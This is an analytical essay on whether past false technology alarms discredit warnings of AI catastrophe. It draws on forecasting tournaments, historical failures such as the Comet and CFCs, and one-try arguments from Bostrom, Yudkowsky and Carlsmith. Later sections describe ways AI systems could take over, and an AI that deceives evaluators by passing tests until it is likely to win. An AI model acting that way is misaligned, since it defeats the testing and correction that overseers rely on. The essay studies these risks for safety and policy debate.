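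To estimate the risk of an asteroid catastrophe, scientists also need to know how big an impact would cause one. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scientists use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor say the whole method works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event.

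That may be too strict. The method works because one process produces small and large impacts, so it meets the test of shared causes. Rocks of all sizes circle the Sun, and gravity brings some of them to Earth. The process also stays the same long enough for us to count the impacts, so one from a century ago is as informative as one from last year.

AI mishaps don't currently meet either condition. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and a system that hides its actions from its operators have different faults, so there is little reason to expect them to fall on one line. The technology also changes every few months, so a slope fitted to the mishaps of 2023 might not hold for the systems of 2026. Nor is there an agreed quantity to use in place of energy. If losses of control did start to form a regular pattern, with many small ones and a few larger ones, extrapolation would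 become much more useful, but the larger ones would already be serious in themselves.

### Forecasters who never go below 1 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record on small questions shows whether to trust their judgement on large ones. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. We wouldn't believe it, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with aliens. They add that even if skill did carry over, we could learn little from a good record about whether someone exaggerates *tail risks*, the risks of rare and very large events.

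The argument depends on how people score forecasts. Under *logarithmic scoring*, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right gets a penalty of 0, and one who said 50 percent gets 0.69. Under *Brier scoring*, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50 percent gets 0.25 either way. Under both rules, forecasters get the lowest penalty on average by giving their honest opinion.

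| Forecast for a rare event | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic penalty if it does | Brier penalty if it doesn't happen | Brier penalty if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Zero | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

Narayanan and Kapoor then compare two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1 in 100 chance. F is the better forecaster, but each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, or about a trillion under Brier scoring, for F to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G.

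So many questions are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions G's extra penalty is around 0.01 under the logarithmic rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all the questions, it is around 0.0001 and 0.000001. Each forecaster's scores also vary by luck, with a variance of about 0.1 per question, so luck typically shifts an average over *N* questions by about the square root of 0.1/*N*. For that shift to be much smaller than G's average extra penalty, *N* has to be about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

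The thought experiment requires more questions than necessary because F and G answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, as people in a forecasting contest do, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. That number is still far larger than in any contest. About a thousand of the questions would concern events with a true chance below 1 percent, and only about five of those events would happen.

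A contest made up of long shots would reveal G's exaggeration even faster. If somebody gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chances are one in a million, probably none will happen. If the 1 percent forecasts were accurate, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of that result. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". They are still right about extinction, because nobody has a list of 300 comparable events to ask about, and a forecaster might exaggerate the danger of AI while being sensible about everything else.

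The logarithmic rule heavily penalizes the opposite mistake. When a rare event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said one in a million scores only 0.01 better than one who said 1 percent. When it does happen, the first forecaster scores 9.2 worse, which cancels the lead from about 900 questions where nothing happened. Someone who said zero can never make up the loss. The Brier penalty is much smaller, since nobody can lose more than 1 on any question. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should choose the higher end of the range, and that published estimates of tail risks may be too high as a result.

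A high forecast for a rare event may be less distorted than it seems. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of an event is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or one in a million. The sensible forecast is the average, about 1 in 200. The average is close to the higher estimate because that estimate accounts for nearly all of the risk, and a forecaster who settled on a much lower figure would understate it.

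Builders who dismiss warnings are also forecasters, usually with forecasts near zero, and scoring rules give them unearned reassurance. As long as no disaster happens, a builder who says "zero" every time gets a perfect score and beats a more careful rival who says "1 in 1,000" every time. Even if the rival is right, a builder who dismisses 300 independent dangers has a 74 percent chance of never being wrong, so a long run of correct dismissals would not be a sign of good judgement.

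When harms are bounded, the mistake eventually shows. A drug maker that assigns zero probability to a fatal side effect will find out it was wrong when patients die, and its record will rightly suffer. The heavy penalty for missing a rare event applies only if someone is left to score the forecast. Human extinction would leave nobody to do that, so the builder's record would look perfect until it happened.

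### The 2022 tournament

The most serious attempt to quantify these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics or *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-range questions. They made forecasts, explained them, and tried to change one another's minds.

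The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, the figures Narayanan and Kapoor cite, but forecasts varied a lot within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group moved the other much during four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

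Nobody could score an extinction forecast, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. In earlier tests, on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it had produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The idea is that thinking hard about a question brings people closer to the truth, so the best way to predict what other careful people will say is to think hard yourself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works where there is little evidence. They also expect later participants to start from the medians published in 2022, so the estimates could converge even if nobody has learned anything.

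By mid-2025, three years later, the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, all of them short-range. They published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Both the superforecasters and the experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was about equal to the third percentile of participants' scores.

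The superforecasters did no better than the subject experts on these 38 questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if we trust any of the 2022 estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because earlier research found that they do better than subject experts. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in green technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

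Individual participants also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The argument from past false alarms relies on a similar rule, which predicts that the feared event won't occur. On most questions, this rule will beat people who have thought hard about the details. But it would have made the same prediction before every disaster in history, so its good score on 38 questions doesn't help identify the exception. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though the evidence that even the median beat the no-change rule was weak.

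The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to find out whose long-range views to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent pattern in the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. A strong correlation would have been hard to find anyway, because there were only 38 questions and the participants were so similar in skill. It would also have been only suggestive, because forecasting the price of hydrogen in 2024 is very different from forecasting extinction.

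The next set of questions will resolve in 2030, and some concern events of intermediate size. Both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then, and the organisers will also check forecasts about nuclear weapons causing significant casualties. The harms in these questions are still limited, but they are much closer to a catastrophe than the price of hydrogen is.

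## Learning from failure, and harms that allow no second try

Builders who judge warnings badly can still have a good safety record if somebody fixes their mistakes afterwards. People who say that societies recover from the harms of technology rely on this, and plenty of history supports their view.

Recovery usually follows a cycle. A company releases a technology, the technology does visible harm, investigators find the cause, engineers fix the fault, and the company releases an improved version. LeCun's comparison of AI with aviation assumes that AI will follow the same cycle.

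### The Comet and the refrigerator

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers, who didn't yet know the cause, made dozens of changes to them. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and the new Comet entered service in 1958.

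Each step in learning from the Comet crashes required something the builder couldn't take for granted. The release had to be small enough for society to survive a failure, and only a handful of Comets were flying. The harm had to be visible and prompt. Investigators needed wreckage and a way to reproduce the failure to find its cause. Engineers had tried to repair the aircraft without knowing the cause, but the repair failed and 21 more people died. The repair also depended on someone having the power to keep the aircraft grounded.

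Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, went through the same cycle far more slowly. Refrigerators in the 1920s used poisonous gases that sometimes leaked and killed people. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley showed that a replacement was neither poisonous nor flammable by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle. Manufacturers put CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and for more than forty years they seemed harmless. Anyone scoring builders' judgements in 1973 would have counted CFCs as a clear success.

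In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers kept making the gases for other uses. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen sharply. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

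The harm from CFCs was bounded, but it was slow to detect and is slow to repair. Nobody could see the gas, the worst damage was over an almost empty continent, and no doctor could trace a skin cancer to a particular spray can. Repair is slow because CFCs last for decades in the air. Governments had some warning only because two outsiders had calculated the danger eleven years before anybody reported the ozone hole.

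The world was also lucky that industry had used chlorine compounds rather than bromine compounds, because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his 1995 lecture that bromine compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify it.

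In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor discuss how hard it can be to trace a harm to its cause. When a self-driving car crashes, people quickly blame the company, and its reputation suffers. People blame social media feeds for many ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so learning from failure may work well for some AI harms and badly for others.

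### Whose success the record shows

De Havilland's engineers had worried about fatigue before the Comet flew. They pressurised a test section of the cabin thousands of times without trouble, but they had already exposed that section to a much higher pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal where cracks were most likely to start. They therefore expected the cabin to last much longer than it did.

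Flying became very safe largely because investigators kept finding out what had gone wrong. Aviation's safety record is therefore good evidence that learning from failure works, but much weaker evidence that aircraft builders could foresee which designs would fail. In many other cases too, a company may have been right that its product would turn out fine, but only because other people found the faults and made the company fix them.

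To judge how well builders would do if they couldn't learn from failures, we would have to count how often they got a new kind of thing right the first time. Crawford's figure that about a quarter of new bridges collapsed in the late 1800s is a rough example. Bridges today are extremely safe, but a society that could build only one bridge, and would perish if it fell, would care about the earlier collapse rate.

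The failure rate of ordinary first attempts probably overstates how often a very careful builder would fail, because someone who expects a second chance has less reason to spend money on getting the first attempt right. But a careful builder can prepare only for the faults it has thought of, and even that preparation can fall short. De Havilland had thought of fatigue, and its Comets still broke up because of it.

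### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The best-known defence of learning from failure is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Wildavsky. He contrasts *anticipation*, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with *resilience*, which means coping with dangers when they appear and learning to do better. He thinks resilience is usually the better strategy.

Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review, explains why. In a free society, huge numbers of people try small new things. Some are harmed, but everyone else learns what the hazards are before committing to a response. A central authority that tries to prevent every accident has to guess which hazards matter, and it blocks the experiments that would have shown which ones do. Wildavsky called that policy "trial without error".

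Wildavsky had used the phrase in a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, four days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) denied that the accident refuted his article, which argued that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. Accidents, he wrote, show that risk is part of life. He added that danger was unlikely to have grown so quickly in so many areas at once, so the reason for the public's new fears probably lay in the public. This is a fairly careful form of the argument from past false alarms, and it may well explain a general rise in anxiety, but it can't establish whether a particular reactor is safe.

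Three Mile Island partly supports Wildavsky. The accident released little radiation, and the industry improved operator training in response. But a small failure helps only if someone understands it and tells the people who need to know in time. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, which came from the same manufacturer, and misleading readings led the operators to cut off emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and came to no great harm. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake eighteen months later.

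Wildavsky's argument also depends on the trials being small. If one person in a million tries something deadly, the rest can learn from it, but nobody is left to learn if a single trial kills everyone. He seems to have accepted this, since he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His defence of trial and error is therefore a good reason to tolerate most new technologies, including most uses of AI, but he left an exception for the kind of harm that people warn AI could cause.

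### The argument that there is only one try

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) made that exception into a general principle. He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He wrote that people learned to manage dangers such as epidemics, car accidents and reactor failures by trial and error, because those disasters happened many times. But he called the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable" for existential risks, which people have to foresee and pay to prevent.

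This follows almost directly from the definition and is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell us how likely any existential disaster is. Bostrom noted that people can estimate the chance of an asteroid disaster from milder impacts, but that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the principle to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarises it, they argue that if anybody builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. In one of their analogies, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company can learn a lot from the lower rungs without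 learning which one is the top.

The book divides AI development into Before, when the systems cannot kill everyone, and After, when they can. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* contrasts failures people can learn from with a failure that "kills the observer". The argument doesn't depend on whether AI improves gradually or in a sudden jump, because either way builders have to apply what they learned Before to conditions they have never tested.

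Yudkowsky restated the argument in May 2026 using space probes and wars (*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*). NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they built it to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. AI builders who plan to correct a system after release could have a similar problem if a fault affects their means of correcting it.

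One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Mars Observer, which failed in 1993 even though NASA had experience with earlier probes, an excellent grasp of the physics, and vacuum chambers for testing equipment. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes during the eleven-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. His other example is France, which learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but lost when Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest in 1940. France had only one chance at the war, even though its soldiers had many chances in individual battles.

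These examples illustrate the argument well, but they are hand-picked, like the coffee thread. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the bad update. One reader of *Irretrievability* pointed out that both sides in a war get only one try, yet one of them often wins, as Germany did with its plan for the Ardennes. Having only one try makes failure more serious and usually more likely, but not certain.

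The Manhattan Project's physicists correctly calculated that their bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026). They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. More than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure. Able people with good theories made both calculations, and it would have been hard to tell beforehand which one was wrong.

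In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how much follows from calling something a "first critical try". He points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since someone killed by poisoned water can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly safe. The argument about AI therefore needs a separate reason to think failure is likely.

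Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing. They manage it by practising under conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough. Two months before the landing, the Apollo 10 astronauts flew their lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that no rehearsal would be similar enough.

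He also asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. He ties it to the moment when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried, and describes four ways in which that could come about:

- One system could take over without help from any other.
- A group of systems could take over if they coordinated.
- Many systems could seek power within a short time, without coordinating, and together overwhelm people.
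- The same could happen over a long time.

He thinks people can and should try to make sure that no single system is ever powerful enough to take over alone. Preventing a group of systems from having that power is harder, because people would probably rely on some AI systems to guard against others. The slow version leaves people more time to notice and correct each attempt, so the ordinary cycle of learning from failure might still work.

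### Gradual deployment and smaller failures

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't hand important decisions to untested machines. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal if it took the order literally, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system would have to perform reliably in many less important jobs before anyone trusted it with a critical one, and one that misread its instructions would fail long before then.

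Narayanan and Kapoor see self-driving cars as an example of this process. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Waymo had the best safety results and became the most successful. They think the market and regulators rewarded safety, and they expect the same in many uses of AI.

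They also place the main defences outside the AI model. For example, email filters and secure browsers protect people from fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure would similarly help against a system that pursued the wrong goals. They add that AI can help defenders by finding weaknesses before attackers do.

They admit that their optimism could fail if competition is unusually fierce, if a single company's agent controls so many devices that one fault would be a catastrophe, or if an agent escapes from a small, obscure user and copies itself. To address concentration, they recommend spreading power out, which is close to Carlsmith's advice.

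In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan cautioned people who had come round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. Their case is about how societies adopt technology, so it shouldn't depend on one model's performance. In May 2026, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they conceded that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Against misuse, they rely instead on society's ability to strengthen its defences faster than attackers exploit new abilities.

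*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is right, because slow adoption gives people time to see failures but doesn't guarantee that the dangerous ones will be among those they see.

### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

The two sides agree on more than their arguments suggest. Yudkowsky accepts that builders can learn from weaker systems, and the incidents of 2026 show that smaller failures do sometimes come first. The dispute is over whether builders can learn enough this way. Another commenter on *Irretrievability* compares it to a painter who knows that selling paintings brings in money but not whether it will cover her rent.

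The one-try argument assumes that the lessons won't be enough, partly because a dangerous system might behave differently once it had the power to win. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a sensible thief would repay the ten dollars. A critical review of the book in Lawfare says that its thesis remains unproven and that it leaves questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system.

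The normal-technology reply assumes that a dangerous tendency will become visible while people can still correct it, and that the fix will remove the tendency rather than just hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and note that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models and now routinely test for it. That supports their view, since it means systems have tried to deceive people before being good enough to get away with it.

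But it matters how well a system can judge its own chances. Suppose an AI system would take control if it could. If it overestimates its abilities, it will try too early, and people will catch it and learn from the attempt. If it judges its chances accurately, it will behave well until it is likely to win. As an invented example, suppose a safe system passes a test 99 percent of the time and a dangerous, overconfident one passes 20 percent of the time. A pass is then about 5 times as likely from the safe system. If the dangerous system is patient and passes 95 percent of the time, a pass is only 1.04 times as likely from the safe system, so the builder learns almost nothing from it.

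Behavioural tests alone would therefore not be enough against a patient system. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that builders can also examine a system's internal workings, though they say the value of this depends on how the system works and how much people invest in the research. Carlsmith also thinks it especially important whether AI systems would actively work against attempts to learn their motives. If researchers could reliably detect hidden motives by examining a system's internal workings, they could find and fix a fault that might otherwise cause a failure nobody could learn from.

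### When precaution pays

Nobody has to settle this dispute before deciding what to do. A simple rule compares a precaution's cost with what it is expected to save. The precaution pays when:

probability of disaster removed > cost of the precaution ÷ loss averted

The reader who gave the AI warning a 20 percent chance of being true lowered that to 11 percent after seeing a fair log of failed warnings. Suppose the same reader gives the same two figures for a warning about a pesticide. Banning the pesticide would remove all of its risk, but delaying AI would remove only a tenth of AI's risk. All the figures in the table are invented.

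| | Banning the pesticide | Delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 billion | $1 trillion |
| Loss if the warning is true | $20 billion | $8,000 trillion |
| Risk it must remove to pay | 15 points | 0.0125 points |
| Risk it removes before reading the log | 20 points | 2 points |
| Risk it removes after reading the log | 11 points | 1.1 points |

The loss from AI is 8 billion lives, valued at $1 million each. That value is much less than American regulators usually allow for a life, and the total leaves out future generations. Seeing the log reverses the decision about the pesticide, because the ban was worth its cost before but not afterwards. The decision about AI stays the same, because the delay would stop being worth its cost only if the risk fell below 1 in 800. For that, the log would have to cut the odds by a factor of about 200, and it cuts them by a factor of 2.

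A much lower starting estimate might not change the decision either. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. If the delay removed a tenth of that risk, the reduction would be 0.038 percentage points, about three times the reduction needed to justify it.

The result is more sensitive to how well the precaution works. If the delay removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth its cost at 20 percent but not at 11 percent, and the log would matter again. So people who want to slow AI down need to show both that the danger is real and that slowing down would help. Delay would also lead to more deaths if it postponed medical advances. If advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths, or a loss of $0.6 trillion at the price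 per life in the table.

### Precautions that add risk

The strongest objection to the rule is that a precaution can increase the danger. Wildavsky argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead people to replace it with one they know much less about (Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*). CFCs were a replacement of that sort. They protected people from poisonous refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer.

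If a delay by careful AI companies lowered the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but let a careless rival get ahead, raising it by 3, the delay would make a catastrophe more likely. The severity of extinction wouldn't justify the delay, because a larger loss makes the added risk worse. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar problem with training models to refuse to find security flaws. Defenders would lose a useful tool, while determined attackers could train their own models.

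Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Limiting nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, even though the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and that adversaries can match the leading systems within months. They want strong justification for rules that act on predicted harms, restrict people who haven't caused any harm or bypass normal lawmaking.

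These are good reasons to examine each precaution separately. They are much weaker as objections to modest measures, such as letting outsiders test systems or requiring companies to report near misses, which leave the technology in use and help people learn from failures. People can also try a precaution and correct it, but nobody can undo an extinction. If a delay proves pointless, the losses it causes will be visible and governments can end it, though they may be slow to do so, as American regulators were with irradiated food.

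### Very small probabilities of very large losses

The rule can also justify too much. Bostrom suggests multiplying the harm of an existential disaster to account for future generations, and in *Existential Risk* he defends *maxipok*, the principle of maximising the chance of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. If the future could hold ten million billion lives, each valued at $1 million, a $1 trillion precaution is worth buying if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely. Someone with a persuasive but unfounded warning could therefore demand a trillion dollars to prevent almost anything, and we could not reject the demand however many similar warnings had proved false.

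A tiny chance of extinction can be cited both for and against a precaution. If there is one chance in ten billion that delaying AI prevents extinction, there may be a similar chance that the delay causes it, for instance because people lack the AI they need to stop a pandemic. Without evidence that one chance is larger, the size of the possible loss gives no reason to choose either option. The case for a precaution needs evidence that it reduces the risk more than it adds to it.

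Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another answer when they call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. Bostrom would still call that a risk, because people must act on what they know at the time. Both views support paying for better measurements, which are most valuable before anyone has to decide.

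In the example, the lives of people already alive justify the delay at any risk above 1 in 800, so the case for precaution against AI doesn't depend on ten million billion future lives. At lower risks, present lives alone don't justify it. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, and that a delay would remove a tenth of it, should be willing to pay about $800 million for the delay, not $1 trillion.

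## Alarms about the end of the world, and what our survival shows

Most false alarms about technology concerned harms from which societies would have recovered. A few warned of the end of the world, and these are much closer in scale to the warning about AI. The best known warnings were that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and that a particle collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In both cases physicists considered the danger, decided it wasn't real and went ahead, and the world survived. People who argue from past false alarms could therefore cite these cases with much more justification than the alarms about coffee.

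### The atmosphere and the black hole

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could have heated the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and so on around the world. But hot air also loses energy as radiation from its electrons escapes. The physicists therefore compared how fast fusion would supply energy with how fast radiation would remove it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high. Even at that rate, they calculated that radiation would remove energy faster than fusion supplied it.

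In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled that the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere was "really at rest" after Emil Konopinski's calculations. The physicists were a little more cautious when they wrote up the work in 1946, after several atomic bombs had exploded. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further study because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

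The second alarm was about the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. Physicists expected any tiny black hole it made to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and two physicists had proposed using colliders to test whether it exists. Critics asked why the safety of the Earth should depend on an untested theory.

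In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which would still protect the Earth if the one before it failed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe them as follows:

1. Several different physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate quickly.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, would already have made charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth, and the Earth is still here. Only black holes that shed their charge could have passed through harmlessly.
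3. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or grow fast. Fast-growing ones would also have formed in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and would have destroyed those stars long ago. Astronomers can see that the stars have survived.

Giddings and Mangano relied on a record of cosmic rays causing the same kind of collisions, often at higher energies, not on people having once been wrong about trains. That record therefore passes the test of shared causes, which the coffee thread fails.

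These cases are evidence for the sceptics, because they show that builders can judge a one-shot danger correctly without a previous disaster to learn from. But the physicists had well-tested theories of how particles behave and could choose pessimistic values for what they didn't know. AI builders have no comparable theory of what a system more capable than people would do. Two successes are also weak evidence that such judgements are reliable, since physicists who got them wrong one time in ten would still have an 81 percent chance of getting both right.

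### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculation can be mistaken, as American bomb designers found when Castle Bravo exploded with more than twice the expected force. Ord and colleagues point out that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To get the probability that the catastrophe will happen, a reader has to allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed:

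P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

In their example, a report puts the odds of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion barely changes that, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. The table compares this with two invented examples about AI.

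| Argument | Chance of catastrophe if it is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report finds a tiny risk | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| A builder says AI can't escape control | 0 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| A pessimist says catastrophe is nearly certain | 99% | 30% | 5% | 71% |

The formula raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones, but it hardly affects moderate ones, which might move from 10 percent to 10.001 percent. It therefore matters most for people who say that the risk from AI is zero or that disaster is certain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about the worry that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could justify banning almost anything. It says this worry isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far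 from tiny." A builder who is 90 percent sure that AI can't escape human control still has to say what would happen in the other 10 percent of cases.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into three kinds. A theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. A model can leave something out, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb failed to account for one form of lithium. Or a calculation can contain an error, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

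Nobody knows how often safety arguments are flawed, but Ord and colleagues offer some clues from medicine. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives are at stake.

They also examine the safety case for an earlier American collider, the RHIC. Some physicists had suggested that it could produce a *strangelet*, a clump of unusual matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis took around 30 steps to conclude that the chance was less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk the analysis estimated.

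Physicists never published odds for a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put them at less than 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> in a talk at Oxford. That may well be right if the physics is right, but nobody can be that sure of the physics. If there were a one in a million chance that the physics was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the overall risk would be one in a trillion. That is still tiny, but it is 10<sup>28</sup> times Mangano's figure.

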